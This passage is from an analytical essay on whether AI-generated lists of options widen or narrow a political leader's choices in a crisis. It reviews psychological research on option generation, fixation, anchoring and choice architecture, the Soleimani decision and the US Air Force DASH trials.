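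The scoring makes people look somewhat worse than they are, because almost anyone's list will look incomplete beside the pooled ideas of a large group. A parking committee can also adopt many ideas at once, whereas a leader in a crisis may need only one that works. But the best individuals came close to the pooled score, so the standard was not impossible.

A bigger problem is that parking is so unlike a blockade. The laboratory ran one study about an international crisis, in which guerrillas had seized a French embassy in an imaginary South American country. Students listed what the French government might do to free the hostages, from the point of view of the government, the guerrillas or the hostages. The point of view had little or no effect on the lists, but the study did not measure how many good options the students missed. Gettys said that results from a single laboratory needed confirmation,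 and invited sceptics to try other tasks. Gettys, Pliske and colleagues later published the work in an academic journal, as *An evaluation of human act generation performance* (1987).

### Money, talent and hints

Students might have missed good ideas because they weren't trying. To check this, the researchers offered one group up to a dollar for each good idea, another group 50 cents for each idea of any kind, and a third group no bonus. The students paid for quality did about as well as those without a bonus. Those paid for quantity did somewhat better, but all three groups still produced only two or three good ideas each. A dollar is a weak substitute for the fear of war, which might make people search harder or seize the first acceptable option.

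Some people did much better. Engelmann and Gettys (1983), in *Ability and Expertise in Act Generation*, asked 12 graduate students in psychology how their department could keep attracting able students. The graduate students averaged 26 distinct ideas each, about twice as many as undergraduates had produced on other problems. To test whether this was due to their knowledge of the department, the researchers gave them the problem of the penniless Canadian, which they had no special knowledge of. They still produced 213 ideas to 127 from 12 undergraduates, and found an average of 5 of the 6 general approaches, against 3.2. They also scored nearly twice as high on a test of divergent thinking, which asked for unusual uses for ordinary objects. The researchers concluded that divergent thinking probably explained the difference, and that the effect of expertise was "unsettled".

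A cabinet could resemble either group. Ministers and senior officials have come through many rounds of selection. If those rounds favoured inventive people, p is higher and a list adds less, but promotion may instead reward judgement, loyalty or stamina. In related experiments, where people had to think of explanations rather than actions, car mechanics and university course advisers, who had not been hired for divergent thinking, left out about as much as people without their expertise.

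Once students said they had no more ideas about parking, the researchers also gave some of them a general hint, in effect asking for ways to get more parking without building more spaces. Others received a specific example of the same idea, such as painting the lines closer together. Students given the general hint found 1.7 new approaches on average, compared with 0.5 for those given a specific example, most of whom just added small variations to it. This suggests that an AI-generated list might widen a discussion more if it included broad headings as well as finished plans. For example, "Offer the blockading government something it wants" gives the leader's advisers more possibilities to explore than one particular offer does.

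The closest thing to an AI option list in this research was a computer memory aid. Students and course advisers saw one or three courses that a student had taken and listed the student's possible majors. The computer then displayed further possibilities, drawn from guesses the researchers had collected from other people. After the display, the average chance that a list included the right major rose from 0.48 to 0.57 for students and from 0.51 to 0.60 for advisers, compared with 0.91 for an ideal list. Guesses made only by the participants, not the computer, added less than 0.01 to the total.

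A machine's list can widen what people consider, at least when the task is guessing a stranger's degree. But the people in that study had already written their own lists, so the machine's list could not discourage them from thinking. In laboratory work where people were given an idea at the start, it did influence them. One puzzle asked people to guess what kind of place had unusual smells, short visits and business hours. Those who began with "bakery" tended to suggest restaurants and flower shops, while those who began with "dump" tended to suggest chemical plants and public toilets. The influence was strongest when the first idea was a kind people rarely thought of by themselves. One unusual option on a list could therefore lead a group to consider options it would otherwise have missed, although people in the puzzle who were given an unusual idea then produced fewer of the common ones.

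### Menus that staff shape

Unlike the Oklahoma students, officials sometimes have a reason to hide a good idea. One way to do so, which Allison mentions, is to place one real alternative between two extremes chosen to make it look sensible.

This may have gone wrong in the case of Qassem Soleimani, Iran's most powerful general. In late December 2019, Pentagon officials gave Donald Trump a menu of responses to attacks by Iranian-backed forces in Iraq. According to a summary by Business Insider, the options included killing Soleimani and striking Iranian ships, missile facilities and militias in Iraq. According to a *New York Times* report republished by Firstpost, officials considered killing Soleimani the most extreme option and did not expect Trump to choose it. The report adds that since 2001 the Pentagon has often offered presidents improbable options to make the others look more acceptable.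 Trump rejected killing Soleimani on 28 December and approved air strikes on a militia instead. He changed his mind a few days later, after watching television coverage of an attack on the American embassy in Baghdad. An American strike killed Soleimani on 3 January 2020.

Bloomberg's *Pentagon Officials Stunned by Trump's Order on Soleimani* points out that this account came from unnamed defence and administration officials. The Day's *National security advisers didn't expect Trump to order attack on Soleimani* (2020), published a day before the *Times* story, also quotes an unnamed official who called the choice unexpected, but who could be one of the same people. But five current and former senior officials told NBC, in a report carried by MSNBC, that Trump had authorised the killing the previous June, on condition that Iranian aggression caused an American's death and that he gave final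 approval. In that case, the option was among the choices because the president had asked for it. Both accounts could be partly true if officials included it because of the June decision and still expected him to refuse.

The episode also complicates the case for longer lists. Friend, Karlin and Schulman argued in the *Washington Post* article *Why did the Pentagon ever give Trump the option of killing Soleimani* that bad military options should not reach any president's desk. The earlier calculation counts only the chance of considering a good option, but a longer list will usually contain more bad ones, and a leader may choose one. Yet an official who removes the bad options also decides which options the leader can choose from.

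Zeev Maoz (1990), in *Framing the National Interest*, explains how this power can work in a group. A group's choice can change during a discussion even if nobody's preferences do, because someone has manipulated the process. A small example shows how. Suppose three ministers are discussing the blockaded island:

- The first prefers a convoy to sanctions, and sanctions to talks.
- The second prefers sanctions to talks, and talks to a convoy.
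- The third prefers talks to a convoy, and a convoy to sanctions.

Suppose three ministers vote on whether to send a convoy, impose sanctions or hold talks. In a choice between two options, the convoy beats sanctions by two to one, sanctions beat talks by two to one, and talks beat the convoy. The official who drafts the list can therefore get any of the three results by leaving out one option, without lying or persuading anyone. If the list included all three, the ministers would at least discover that no option beats both of the others. Few cabinets settle a crisis by majority vote, and a president can overrule everyone, but a president who relies on advisers still chooses from the options they present.

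Maoz's real cases come from American and Israeli crises. In December 1981 most of the Israeli cabinet rejected a plan for a large invasion of Lebanon, but defence minister Ariel Sharon and prime minister Menachem Begin kept returning with proposals. In May 1982 a more limited plan had majority support, but seven of the eighteen ministers voted against it, and the government shelved it again. After the invasion began in June, Sharon repeatedly had the army advance without the cabinet's approval. When ministers met on 24 June to discuss one such advance near Beirut, it was almost complete, and they approved continuing it. A fuller list of options would not have solved this problem, because ministers could no longer choose not to start the advance.

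A second source of options could help more where one person controls what the leader sees. Maoz gives the Nixon administration as an example, since almost all information on foreign policy reached the president through his national security adviser, Henry Kissinger. A president in that position could ask an AI model what the adviser's paper had left out. The model would have no career or budget to protect. But if the adviser also wrote the prompt, or his department had built the system, the second list could have the same slant as the first. A similar worry came up at the Carnegie workshop about systems built by the Defense Department.

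### The Air Force trials

The best evidence that machines can produce options quickly comes from the US Air Force's Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH) trials. In DASH-2, which ended in August 2025, seven teams had two weeks to build software to help battle staff match weapons to targets. Henley (2025), writing for the Air Force in *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy*, reported that the software made recommendations in under ten seconds, produced 30 times as many options as people working alone, and was about as accurate.

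Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) reports a more modest account from Major General Robert Claude, a member of the project team. He told reporters that people produced three courses of action in about 16 minutes, while the AI tools produced ten in about eight seconds. The tools were therefore about 400 times as fast per option, but they produced only a little over three times as many options. The official figure of 30 may come from counting everything the tools produced in a fixed period. Claude also said that not all the AI plans would have worked. They had subtle errors, such as choosing a sensor that did not suit the weather, which are harder for a tired reader to spot than absurd ones.

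DASH-3, held that autumn with American, Canadian and British personnel, produced more impressive results. Henley (2026), in *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, reported that people took about 19 minutes to develop courses of action, and 48 percent of their options were viable and tactically valid. The AI systems took under a minute, and 97 percent of the best system's options met the same standard. If these figures held up elsewhere, they would answer the common objection that the extra options on long lists are mostly rubbish.

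In Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment*, Colonel John Ohlund, who led the project, explained that the comparison favoured the machines in several ways. The organisers deliberately gave people problems outside their normal training and put them under pressure. One participant was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. Everyone received about 20 pages of briefing documents, which some people forgot or misremembered. The company behind the best system had reformatted the data and translated the text so that its software could use them. The comparison also sets the best system's 97 percent against 48 percent for people in general. Ohlund said none of the tools was ready for operational use.

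The tasks matter even more than the conditions. DASH-2 was about striking targets that someone had already chosen. DASH-3 was broader and included rerouting aircraft from a damaged base and protecting a disabled ship, but participants still received the commander's aims in advance. Evaluators can check whether an aircraft has enough fuel for a route or whether a missile can reach its target, but they have no similar test for whether a hostile government would accept an offer or whether a leader should want to end the blockade by force. The trials therefore measured how fast the tools worked, how many options they produced and whether they were valid. They did not test whether the tools could suggest a new political aim or a way out that avoided fighting.

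First Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, who took part in DASH-3, said that the AI gave her team "a solid starting point to build from". That may be exactly what a busy planning staff needs, but it is less clear whether a leader should start from the same place as the AI.

### From battle plans to advice on war

AI tools could also affect the decision to go to war, because political leaders depend on senior commanders to tell them which military options exist, what each would require and what might follow. Commanders rely heavily on intuition, especially when time is short, and good intuition takes years of experience to develop. When they are tired, they also tend to leave out guidance their staffs need. An AI system could assess many courses of action against the terrain, the weather, the state of both sides' forces and the likely harm to civilians, then rank them. It could also diagram how an operation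 might unfold, or test an assumption by simulating an alternative. The commander would still decide what to recommend, but would have more evidence and might be less tired.

This is a reasonable argument for better military advice, but it only partly supports the claim that AI widens a leader's choices. One of the main attractions of such a system is that it would save time by reducing the number of courses of action that the staff develops in detail. The system might search more widely than before, considering hundreds of options, but the leader might see only three. Whether those three gave the leader a wider choice would depend on how the system ranked the options. The information the system handles best is also mostly military, because armed forces have detailed data on terrain and equipment and much less on what an opponent would accept. A leader might then have to compare a military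 option supported by maps and casualty estimates with a diplomatic option described in two sentences.

A longer list is also not necessarily more varied. In one of the Oklahoma experiments, pairs of students worked on the parking problem in separate rooms while a computer showed each of them the other's ideas as they came in. Both believed the ideas came from an experimental AI program. These pairs listed 41 percent more actions than pairs whose members worked alone and had their lists merged afterwards. But about two-thirds of the extra actions were minor variations on what the partner had already suggested, and the overall performance score was only 6.9 percent higher, which was not statistically significant. Since the suggestions came from another student, the result is better evidence of how people respond to a stream of ideas than of what AI can offer.

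The adviser's page for the blockaded island could have the same weakness. Escorting merchant ships and flying in supplies would both get past the blockade. Sanctions and an appeal to the United Nations would both put pressure on the blockading government, and a concession would give it a reason to stop. If the other five entries were variations on these, the Oklahoma researchers might count ten options but only three limbs. A leader who had already thought of all three would gain some detail from the list but no new approach. A second list from another AI model might not add one either, since different models tend to give similar answers.

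## The case that AI lists narrow a leader's choices

A language model writes ten options in the same confident tone whether or not it has missed the best one. An official's own draft often shows where the work stopped, with marks such as a question mark or a note to ring the embassy, but the model's list has none. According to the case for narrowing, the leader and her advisers therefore take the list as finished and stop searching, and they cannot notice that an option is missing if they have never seen it.

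The case for narrowing is a claim about s in the earlier calculation, the share by which a list reduces the group's own chance of finding the good option. It holds only if people overlook more with a list than without one. Showing that people overlook things isn't enough, because the Oklahoma students missed most of the good ideas about parking, and thought they had nearly finished, without seeing any list.

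The argument is strongest when the list is good, because people throw away a silly list and start again but have no reason to discard a sensible one. The good list in the earlier example helped on average, but whenever it lacked the good option, it halved the group's chance of finding it, and nobody in the room could have known the option was missing.

### Strategic imagination in a nuclear crisis

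The most ambitious version of the argument concerns nuclear crises, and holds that the narrowing can start before anyone writes a list. Defence planners distinguish forecasting, which estimates from data how likely an event is, from foresight, which imagines many possible futures so that fewer come as a surprise. Generative AI can blur the two, because a model can present an imagined attack with a percentage, a map and a timetable, just as it would present an estimate based on evidence. Officials under pressure may then treat one possibility as a prediction and plan for it.

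Even a long list narrows a leader's options if every item assumes the same interpretation of the crisis. Suppose an adviser's AI system describes the blockade of an island as the first stage of an invasion. All ten options it lists may then be responses to an invasion, leaving out an offer that would have satisfied a government with smaller aims.

Officials who see simulated nuclear attacks week after week may also find nuclear use easier to contemplate. Models learn from writing about past crises, and historians have written far more about wars and near-wars than about disputes that faded away. But by the definition used here, an extra extreme option narrows a leader's choices only if it pushes milder ones out of the discussion. Simulations could also make some options impossible in practice. If one government raises its alert level because of a simulated attack, and its rival's system classifies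 the alert as preparation for a real one, the two governments may lose the chance to meet quietly within days.

These chains of events are plausible, but the support for them comes from past intelligence failures and invented scenarios, not from tests with officials. International relations scholars Marcus Holmes and Nicholas Wheeler argue something closer to the opposite, that a machine's unemotional analysis could help leaders understand an adversary and find more room for restraint.

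*Towards a better understanding of human bias in nuclear decision-making* (Pogrebna and Paul, 2026) describes a workshop run by the European Leadership Network, a security policy group. Analysts, former military advisers, behavioural scientists and technology developers worked through the same simulated nuclear crisis three times. The first round had no disruptive technology. The second added AI-generated misinformation, faked video and cyber disruption, and the third also had AI-based warnings about points where bias might enter. Pogrebna and Paul concluded that AI sometimes produced premature certainty and sometimes led people to consider more alternatives. One participant said that "the AI gave us confidence", while another complained of not knowing what it was optimising for.

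The participants trusted the AI when it agreed with them and dismissed it when it did not. This counts against the strongest form of the narrowing argument, because people who accept only what they already believe are not letting a machine limit their discussion. They may still stop looking for options sooner, since agreement from a machine feels like confirmation. It isn't possible to tell from the workshop how often that happens. Everyone played the rounds in the same order, so practice could explain a change between them, and the conclusions come from participants' reflections rather than a count of the options they considered.

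### The car that would not start

The classic experiment on incomplete lists used a fault tree, a diagram that sorts the ways a system could fail into branches. Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978) used a tree for a car that won't start, but noted that one could draw such a tree for many problems, including a failure of the system for recalling America's nuclear bombers.

The full tree had six named branches (battery, starting system, fuel system, ignition, other engine problems, and mischief) and a seventh for "all other problems". Some students saw the full tree, and others saw a version with three branches missing. The researchers asked them to divide 100 imagined delays, all caused by a car failing to start, among the branches they saw. Students who noticed the missing branches should have added those branches' share to "all other problems".

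The figures in *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) show that the students moved very little of the missing branches' share to "all other problems". The last column gives the combined share that the other students or mechanics, who saw the full tree, assigned to the missing branches and "all other problems".

| Who judged | Branches removed | "Other", full tree | "Other", shortened tree | What it should have been |
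|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students | Starting, ignition, mischief | 7.8% | 14.0% | 46.8% |
| Students | Battery, fuel, engine | 7.8% | 22.7% | 61.1% |
| Mechanics | Starting, ignition, mischief | 6.0% | 21.5% | 44.1% |

In the first row, "other" should have gained 39 percentage points but gained only about 6, or 16 percent of the missing share. In the second row, it gained 28 percent of the missing share. Most of the rest went to the branches still on the page. Students who saw the full tree blamed the battery for 26 percent of failures, while those who saw the first shortened tree blamed it for 43 percent.

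The mechanics had about 15 years' experience on average. Slovic and colleagues describe them as almost as insensitive to the omissions as the students, which seems a little harsh, because the mechanics accounted for about 41 percent of the missing share and the students only 16 percent on the same tree. That difference is uncertain, since only 13 mechanics saw the full tree and 16 the shortened one. Still, even experienced mechanics missed more than half of what the shortened tree left out.

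The instructions even included a caution that the categories "probably don't cover all possibilities". AI models often end a list with a similar caution, but this evidence suggests it would have little effect. In a second study, people who saw a shortened tree also judged starting failures of every kind to be less likely. A leader who reads three ways a convoy could go wrong might likewise think it safer than if she had read six.

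But the experiment doesn't measure s, because it compared a complete list with an incomplete one and no group worked without a list. The mechanics might have overlooked the ignition just as often with a blank sheet of paper. The experiment shows that people fail to notice gaps in a list, which the narrowing argument depends on, but it doesn't show that the list made them think of fewer possibilities. The researchers also had no records of why cars fail, so the "correct" shares are only estimates from other people who saw the full tree.

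Part of the shift may come from how a list divides up the possibilities rather than from forgetting, so a list could have this effect even when it leaves nothing out. According to the abstract in *Fault Trees*, the 2012 reprint of the study by Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein, people gave a branch more importance when it appeared as two branches. Craig Fox and Robert Clemen argued in *Subjective Probability Assessment in Decision Analysis* (2005) that people begin by giving each category an equal share of the probability and then adjust too little. If an adviser's page has four lines on military action and one called "diplomacy", the leader may give diplomacy less thought than she would have given it under four headings.

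### Why the missing branches stayed missing

A reader could also reasonably assume that whoever drew the tree had included everything important, and so give "all other problems" a small share. Russo and Kolzow's *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees* (1994) tested this explanation, called credibility, against two others, availability and ambiguity. Under the availability explanation, people judge how common something is by how easily examples come to mind, and the causes on the missing branches don't come to mind. Under the ambiguity explanation, someone who thinks of a missing cause may be unsure where it belongs and put it under a listed branch, for example by counting a bad starter connection as a battery problem.

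The researchers varied how credible the story behind the tree was. To separate the other two explanations, availability and ambiguity, they observed how people came up with causes and, separately, how they sorted causes into categories. Availability was a broad problem, and ambiguity made it worse where a tree's designers could not eliminate it. Credibility explained none of the shortfall, although people had clear ideas about what a credible tree should look like.

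If Russo and Kolzow are right, a leader could distrust an AI model completely and still fail to think of the options it left out. Writers who worry about AI-generated lists often blame excessive trust in the machine, and trust could add to the problem. Russo and Kolzow's work doesn't rule that out, because their participants were judging a diagram with a cover story rather than the output of a system that had been right all week.

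### Reminders that make people forget

Some memory experiments do include a group without a list. In *An Examination of Trace Storage in Free Recall* (1968), the psychologist Norman Slamecka had people learn a list of words and then gave some of them part of it as a reminder. Those who got the reminder recalled fewer of the remaining words than those who didn't. Psychologists call this part-list cueing. It also happens with general knowledge. Karchmer and Winograd found in 1971 that people who had just studied the names of some American states recalled fewer of the others.

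Psychologists disagree about why seeing some items from a set makes the others harder to remember. One explanation is that the listed items become so easy to remember that they keep coming to mind and block the rest. Another is that each person recalls a set of memories in their own order, which someone else's selection disrupts. An adviser who would have gone from the Berlin airlift to the talks that ended the Berlin blockade may never think of the talks if a list turns her attention to convoys. The second explanation is more hopeful because it implies that the memories should return once the list is removed. Many of them did in several experiments, but not in all.

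For a cabinet, this is direct evidence that s can be above zero, but only for options that somebody already knows. Several of Kennedy's officials had discussed blockading Cuba in August 1962, so a list of air strikes could in principle have made a blockade harder for them to recall in October. The effect is usually modest, and a group that returns to the problem for several days has many more chances to remember than someone given a few minutes in a laboratory.

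Some reminders help people recall more. In 1966 Endel Tulving and Zena Pearlstone tested people's memory for lists of words. People who were given the names of the words' categories, such as types of animal, recalled far more words than people who weren't. This fits the Oklahoma result with general hints, and is another reason to put broad headings on an AI list.

### Copying an example with known flaws

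The engineer David Jansson and the psychologist Steven Smith ran the best-known experiments on fixation, published as *Design Fixation* (1991). They gave engineering students a design problem and showed some of them a sample solution. One task was to design a disposable coffee cup that would not spill, without using a straw or mouthpiece, but the sample design had both. Students who saw it were more likely to include these forbidden features in their own designs than students who saw no sample. Jansson and Smith also found fixation among professional engineers.

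Both groups produced about the same number of designs, but those of the students who had the sample were more like it. Likewise, a cabinet that adds five options to an AI adviser's list might feel that it has gone well beyond the list when it has only found more ways of getting ships past the blockade.

People can copy what several examples have in common, even if no one option in a varied list of ten should influence them as strongly as a single sample would. Smith, Ward and Schumacher (1993), in *Constraining Effects of Examples in a Creative Generation Task*, asked students to invent creatures for an imaginary planet. Students who first saw three examples, all with four legs, antennae and a tail, gave their own creatures these features more often than students who saw none. Asking them to make their creatures as different from the examples as possible did not remove the effect. Ten options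 for the blockaded island might all rest on the assumption that the blockade must end this month, and telling ministers to think differently from the list would not necessarily get them to question that.

Training seems to affect fixation. In the 1990s, Terry Purcell and John Gero compared designers from different fields and found much less fixation among industrial designers than among mechanical engineers, perhaps because industrial designers learn to value being different. Diplomats and generals may differ in the same way, but nobody has tested this.

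### What anchoring can and can't support

Warnings about AI lists mention anchoring more often than fixation, although the evidence for anchoring is less direct. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman's *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974) describes the best-known experiment, in which people watched a wheel of fortune stop at 10 or 65. They said whether the percentage of United Nations members that were African was higher or lower than that number, then estimated the percentage. The median estimate was 25 percent in the group that saw 10 and 45 percent in the group that saw 65.

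Professional training does not prevent this. In *Playing Dice With Criminal Sentences* (2006), Englich, Mussweiler and Strack had German legal professionals read about a shoplifter and throw a pair of dice loaded to total 3 or 9. The researchers then asked whether her sentence should be more or fewer months than the total. Those who threw a 3 recommended about five months on average, and those who threw a 9 recommended about eight.

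Anchoring supports the claim about lists only by analogy, because options such as "escort the merchant ships" and "offer talks" do not lie on a scale as these numbers do. It does apply directly to numbers inside a list, such as the model's figure for how many warships a convoy would need.

The analogy is closer if one explanation of anchoring is right. On this explanation, people considering whether a number could be right think of facts that support it, and those facts then influence their answer. Sieck, Merkle and Van Zandt (2007), in *Option fixation*, propose a similar process for choices between words. Asked whether Shakespeare came from Stratford-on-Avon or London, a person picks the more familiar answer, searches memory for reasons why it is true, and hardly considers the other. This should make people overconfident. As this process predicts, people in two experiments were less overconfident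 when they judged each answer separately, as though it were the only one offered.

Quiz questions come with their answers, so these experiments test how people treat the options they are given and don't test whether people look for others. A leader might choose the most familiar of ten options, build a good case for it and feel sure enough to stop there. But Sieck and colleagues point out that considering options one at a time may be the only practical method when the options are very numerous and poorly defined. Kennedy's advisers mostly worked this way, which allowed them to revise the blockade as they went.

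### Defaults, order and decoys

A list can also narrow a choice without affecting anyone's search for options, if its layout keeps the group from properly considering a good one. Research on choice architecture gives some idea of how wrong the earlier formula was to assume that the group considers everything on the page.

Defaults strongly affect what people choose in some settings. In *Do Defaults Save Lives?* (2003), Eric Johnson and Daniel Goldstein asked people online to imagine that they had moved to a new state and had to confirm or change their status as organ donors. When the default was not to be a donor, 42 percent chose to donate, compared with 82 percent when the default was to be one. An AI model that marks one option "recommended" gives a leader something like a default. Defaults work partly because changing them takes effort and partly because they look like advice. The effort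 matters little to a president, whose staff will do the work, but a president might still be swayed by what looks like advice.

The order of a list can affect even experts. *It's Good to Be First* (Feenberg, Ganguli and colleagues, 2017) studied the National Bureau of Economic Research's weekly email of new economics papers, which at the time listed them in an effectively random order. The first paper on the list was about 30 percent more likely to be viewed, downloaded and later cited. Economists who skim an email have little at stake, and ministers would presumably read all of a list of ten options. But a staff officer who has to cut those ten to three may skim as the economists did.

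A decoy is an option that makes another look better. Suppose a leader is torn between a convoy, which is fast but dangerous, and talks, which are slow but safe. Someone adds a delayed convoy, which is as dangerous as the first and slower, but still faster than talks. Nobody should choose the delayed convoy, but the first convoy is now clearly better than one of the alternatives. Huber, Payne and Puto showed in 1982 that adding such an option could raise the share of people choosing the one it resembled. But Sybil Yang and Michael Lynn reported in 2014 that only 11 of their 91 attempts to produce the effect had reliably worked. Crisis briefings mostly describe options in words, and Yang and Lynn also found that the effect was weaker when options were described in words or pictures instead of numbers.

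Estimates of how well such techniques work overall have fallen sharply. *The Effectiveness of Nudging* (2022), by Mertens, Herberz and colleagues, combined more than 200 studies of choice architecture, covering over two million participants, and found an average effect of 0.43 standard deviations. If an intervention moved everyone by that amount, about 67 percent of recipients would score above the average of non-recipients, compared with 50 percent if it had no effect.

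But researchers are more likely to publish an experiment that works than one that doesn't. Maier, Bartoš and colleagues reanalysed the same data in a reply that year, *No Evidence for Nudging After Adjusting for Publication Bias*. After adjusting for this bias, they estimated an average effect of 0.04, which turns the 67 percent into about 52, and they could not rule out an average of zero. The results varied so widely that some interventions probably do work. Another comparison suggests that the published record is too favourable. In *RCTs to Scale* (2022), Stefano DellaVigna and Elizabeth Linos found that trials in academic journals raised the target behaviour by an average of 8.7 percentage points. They also had access to the full records of two large American "nudge units", which run such interventions for governments, and the average in those trials was 1.4 points.

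So it would be a mistake to assume that appearing ninth on a list lowers a cabinet's chance of considering an option by a standard amount. Most of these studies also concern what people eat, save or sign up for, where nobody else in the room argues for the ninth option.

### From the laboratory to the cabinet room

The experiments on memory and fixation give the best reason to think that s is above zero, because they compare people who saw examples with people who did not. They don't show how large s would be for a cabinet. Their tasks took minutes, and a participant who forgot a word or drew a straw on a coffee cup lost nothing. Ministers facing a war have more reason to keep looking, but they are also tired and frightened, which may make them stop sooner. Trials in which people work from an AI model's own suggestions are closer to the adviser's page, though most have involved tasks such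 as writing and design.

Experience offers only limited protection, since mechanics, engineers, lawyers and economists all showed some version of these effects. But each of them was working alone on a problem that someone else had set, and the students judging the fault tree had nobody to speak up for the ignition system. A cabinet contains people who want different things and have staffs to help them get it. If the foreign minister has spent a week preparing an offer to the blockading government, she will notice at once that the list leaves it out and say so.

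When Kennedy's numbered options left out the blockade in 1962, McNamara and Thompson were in the room to bring it back. A leader who reads an AI-generated list late at night with one adviser may have nobody to point out a missing option.

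## The case that finding options is not the main difficulty

A missing option does harm only if someone would have used it. The leader facing the blockade can probably think of offering the other government something without AI. She is less likely to know whether that government would accept the offer, whether her own parliament would tolerate it, or whether it is better than waiting another week. On this view, leaders usually have enough options, and crises go badly because leaders misjudge those options or can't get them accepted at home or by the adversary. A list of ten options then does little good or harm, because it speeds up a search that leaders already do well enough.

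For a good option to succeed, the group has to consider it and adopt it, and the other government has to accept it, so the overall chance is the product of the chances of these three steps. If the group considers the option 80 percent of the time, adopts it in a quarter of those cases, and then gains the other government's acceptance half the time, the overall chance is 0.8 × 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.10. A list that ensured the group always considered the option would raise the overall chance to 0.125, while doubling the chance of adoption would raise it to 0.20. But if the group considers the option only 10 percent of the time, the overall chance starts at 0.0125, and the same list would multiply it by ten.

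Most of the disagreement with people who favour lists is therefore about the first number. The Oklahoma students missed most of the good ideas about parking, which suggests that this number could be low. Those who think leaders have enough options can answer that students are the wrong people to test.

### Experts who rarely compare

The psychologist Gary Klein studied fire commanders in the 1980s and found that they seldom weighed one option against another. His recognition-primed decision model, which he presented to the US Army in *Strategies of Decision Making*, describes how they decided. A commander recognises a fire as a familiar kind. She then knows which signs to watch, what should happen next, what she can hope to achieve, and an action that usually works. She imagines carrying out the action and orders it if it works in her imagination. If it nearly works, she adjusts it, and if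 it fails, she moves to the next action that comes to mind. When the fire behaves unexpectedly, she reconsiders what kind of fire it is.

In this account, most of the skill is in reading the situation. According to a related theory in Klein's *Decision Making in Action* (1993), people sometimes build a plausible explanation from the information they have and choose an action that fits it. A leader who reads the blockade as a bluff and one who reads it as the start of an invasion would choose different options from the same list, and the list would not show which leader was right.

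Joseph Johnson and Markus Raab gave this idea a sharper test in 2003. They showed handball players a video of an attack, stopped it, and asked what the player with the ball should do. According to Del Missier, Visentini and Mäntylä's *Option generation in decision making* (2015), the players' later options tended to be worse than their earlier ones, and players who came up with more options made poorer and less consistent choices. Johnson and Raab called the sensible strategy "take the first", which means acting on one of the first options that come to mind. They explained that the situation brings to mind the action most closely associated with it, which then brings to mind others that are less and less related to the first.

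Klein and three colleagues found something similar in 1995 when they studied chess players, whose first ideas for a move were often good. But Del Missier and colleagues also cite that study as evidence that experienced players leave out good options. Both can be true, because a player who thinks of a strong move first can still miss a stronger one.

Choosing a pass in handball is also very different from making a cabinet decision in a crisis. A player has seconds to act, can draw on thousands of earlier attacks, and learns at once whether the pass worked. In 2009 Klein and Daniel Kahneman, who had come to opposite views of intuition, agreed in a joint article that it deserves trust only where situations are regular enough to learn from and people have had the chance to learn. Few leaders have faced even one naval blockade, so they have had little chance to learn how to handle one.

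### Further down the list

People without special expertise show the same decline on everyday problems. *The shape of option generation in open-ended decision problems* (Srinivasan, Acierno and Phillips, 2022) asked 477 people what they could do in various predicaments, such as having a sick partner who needs a medicine they can't afford. Each person wrote six or eight options per problem, in order. In one experiment people also rated how good each of their own options was, and in another how rational. The average ratings fell steadily from the first option to the last. The study also used a language model to compare the options' meanings, and found that different people's first options were more alike than their later ones.

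The steady decline in ratings makes the result look stronger than it is. The correlations between an option's position and its average rating were above 0.9, but each was based on only six or eight averages. They show that later options were rated lower, but give little indication of how much lower. People also had to fill every slot, so some of the last entries were probably padding. One participant, asked about a friend whose arm was trapped in a crevice on a hike, started with "cut her arm off", suggested "ask friends for help" only fourth, and ended with "nothing more can be done". An adviser who demands exactly ten options from an AI model may get padding too.

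For a leader, the quality of the final choice matters more than the average quality of the list. Del Missier and colleagues measured both. They gave 141 students six minutes on each of three problems: parking in a city centre, a children's charity that has lost its public funding, and energy use at home. The students wrote as many options as they could and then picked the one they thought best. Trained raters scored every option for usefulness. The table gives the correlation between the number of options a student wrote and three measures of quality. A correlation of zero means the number of options doesn't predict quality.

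| Problem | Quality of the best option | Average quality, allowing for the best option | Quality of the option chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parking | 0.05 | −0.18 | −0.01 |
| Charity | 0.27 | −0.21 | 0.08 |
| Energy | 0.31 | 0.03 | 0.14 |

Students who wrote more options had a stronger best option in two of the problems, and the average quality of their options was lower in two. None of the correlations in the last column was statistically significant, so students with long lists did not choose noticeably better than students with short ones.

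That last column is some of the best evidence for the view that finding options is not the main difficulty, because the students with more good material seem to have made little use of it. The reason may be that thinking of options and judging them are different skills. In the study, students who could think of many uses for a brick wrote more options but did no better on a separate test of applying decision rules accurately. If so, a list helps only with the first skill. But the study compared students with one another and gave nobody extra options, so it can't show how a good addition would have affected a student with a short list.

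A list with a low average can also contain one excellent option. Suppose a leader has three options worth 70, 65 and 60 points out of 100, and would choose the first. An AI adds six worth 30 each and one worth 95. The average falls from 65 to 47, but if she always recognises the best option, she gains 25 points. If she picks at random, she can expect only 47, less than the 70 she would have had without the AI's list. She breaks even if she recognises the best option about 53% of the time and otherwise picks at random from the other nine, which average about 42. So whether a longer list helps can depend on how well the leader judges the options.

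### When past success is a poor guide

The first options people think of may be good because they have worked before. *Generating Options and Choosing Between Them Depend on Distinct Forms of Value Representation* (Morris, Phillips and colleagues, 2021) reports nine experiments with 3,972 Americans, which found two separate steps. People first think of a few options that have succeeded in the past, even when that success is irrelevant to the current problem. They then work out which of these suits the problem. Someone planning dinner after having a tooth out may think of her favourite dishes and then reject the steak. The method is quick and usually good enough, but she may never think of soup if she seldom enjoys it.

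This is a problem for anyone who wants leaders to trust their first ideas. People think carefully only at the second step, and they can't choose an option that the first step left out. A leader who rose by facing down opponents may think of five ways to face down the blockading government, weigh them carefully and choose the best. Her past successes are less relevant the more the crisis differs from anything in her career. The experiments covered ordinary choices by members of the public. A cabinet also pools several careers, though ministers who have served together for years may have learned the same lessons.

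Evidence from the police also counts against a simple rule of taking the first option. Ward, Suss and colleagues (2011), in *Skill-based differences in option generation in a complex task*, put law enforcement officers in simulated incidents and recorded what they were thinking. They counted the ways an officer interpreted events separately from the actions the officer considered. For example, an officer who sees a man reach into his coat might think of a gun, a phone and an identity card before considering what to do. Success depended on the combination of the two counts, and having few options was not enough to explain it.

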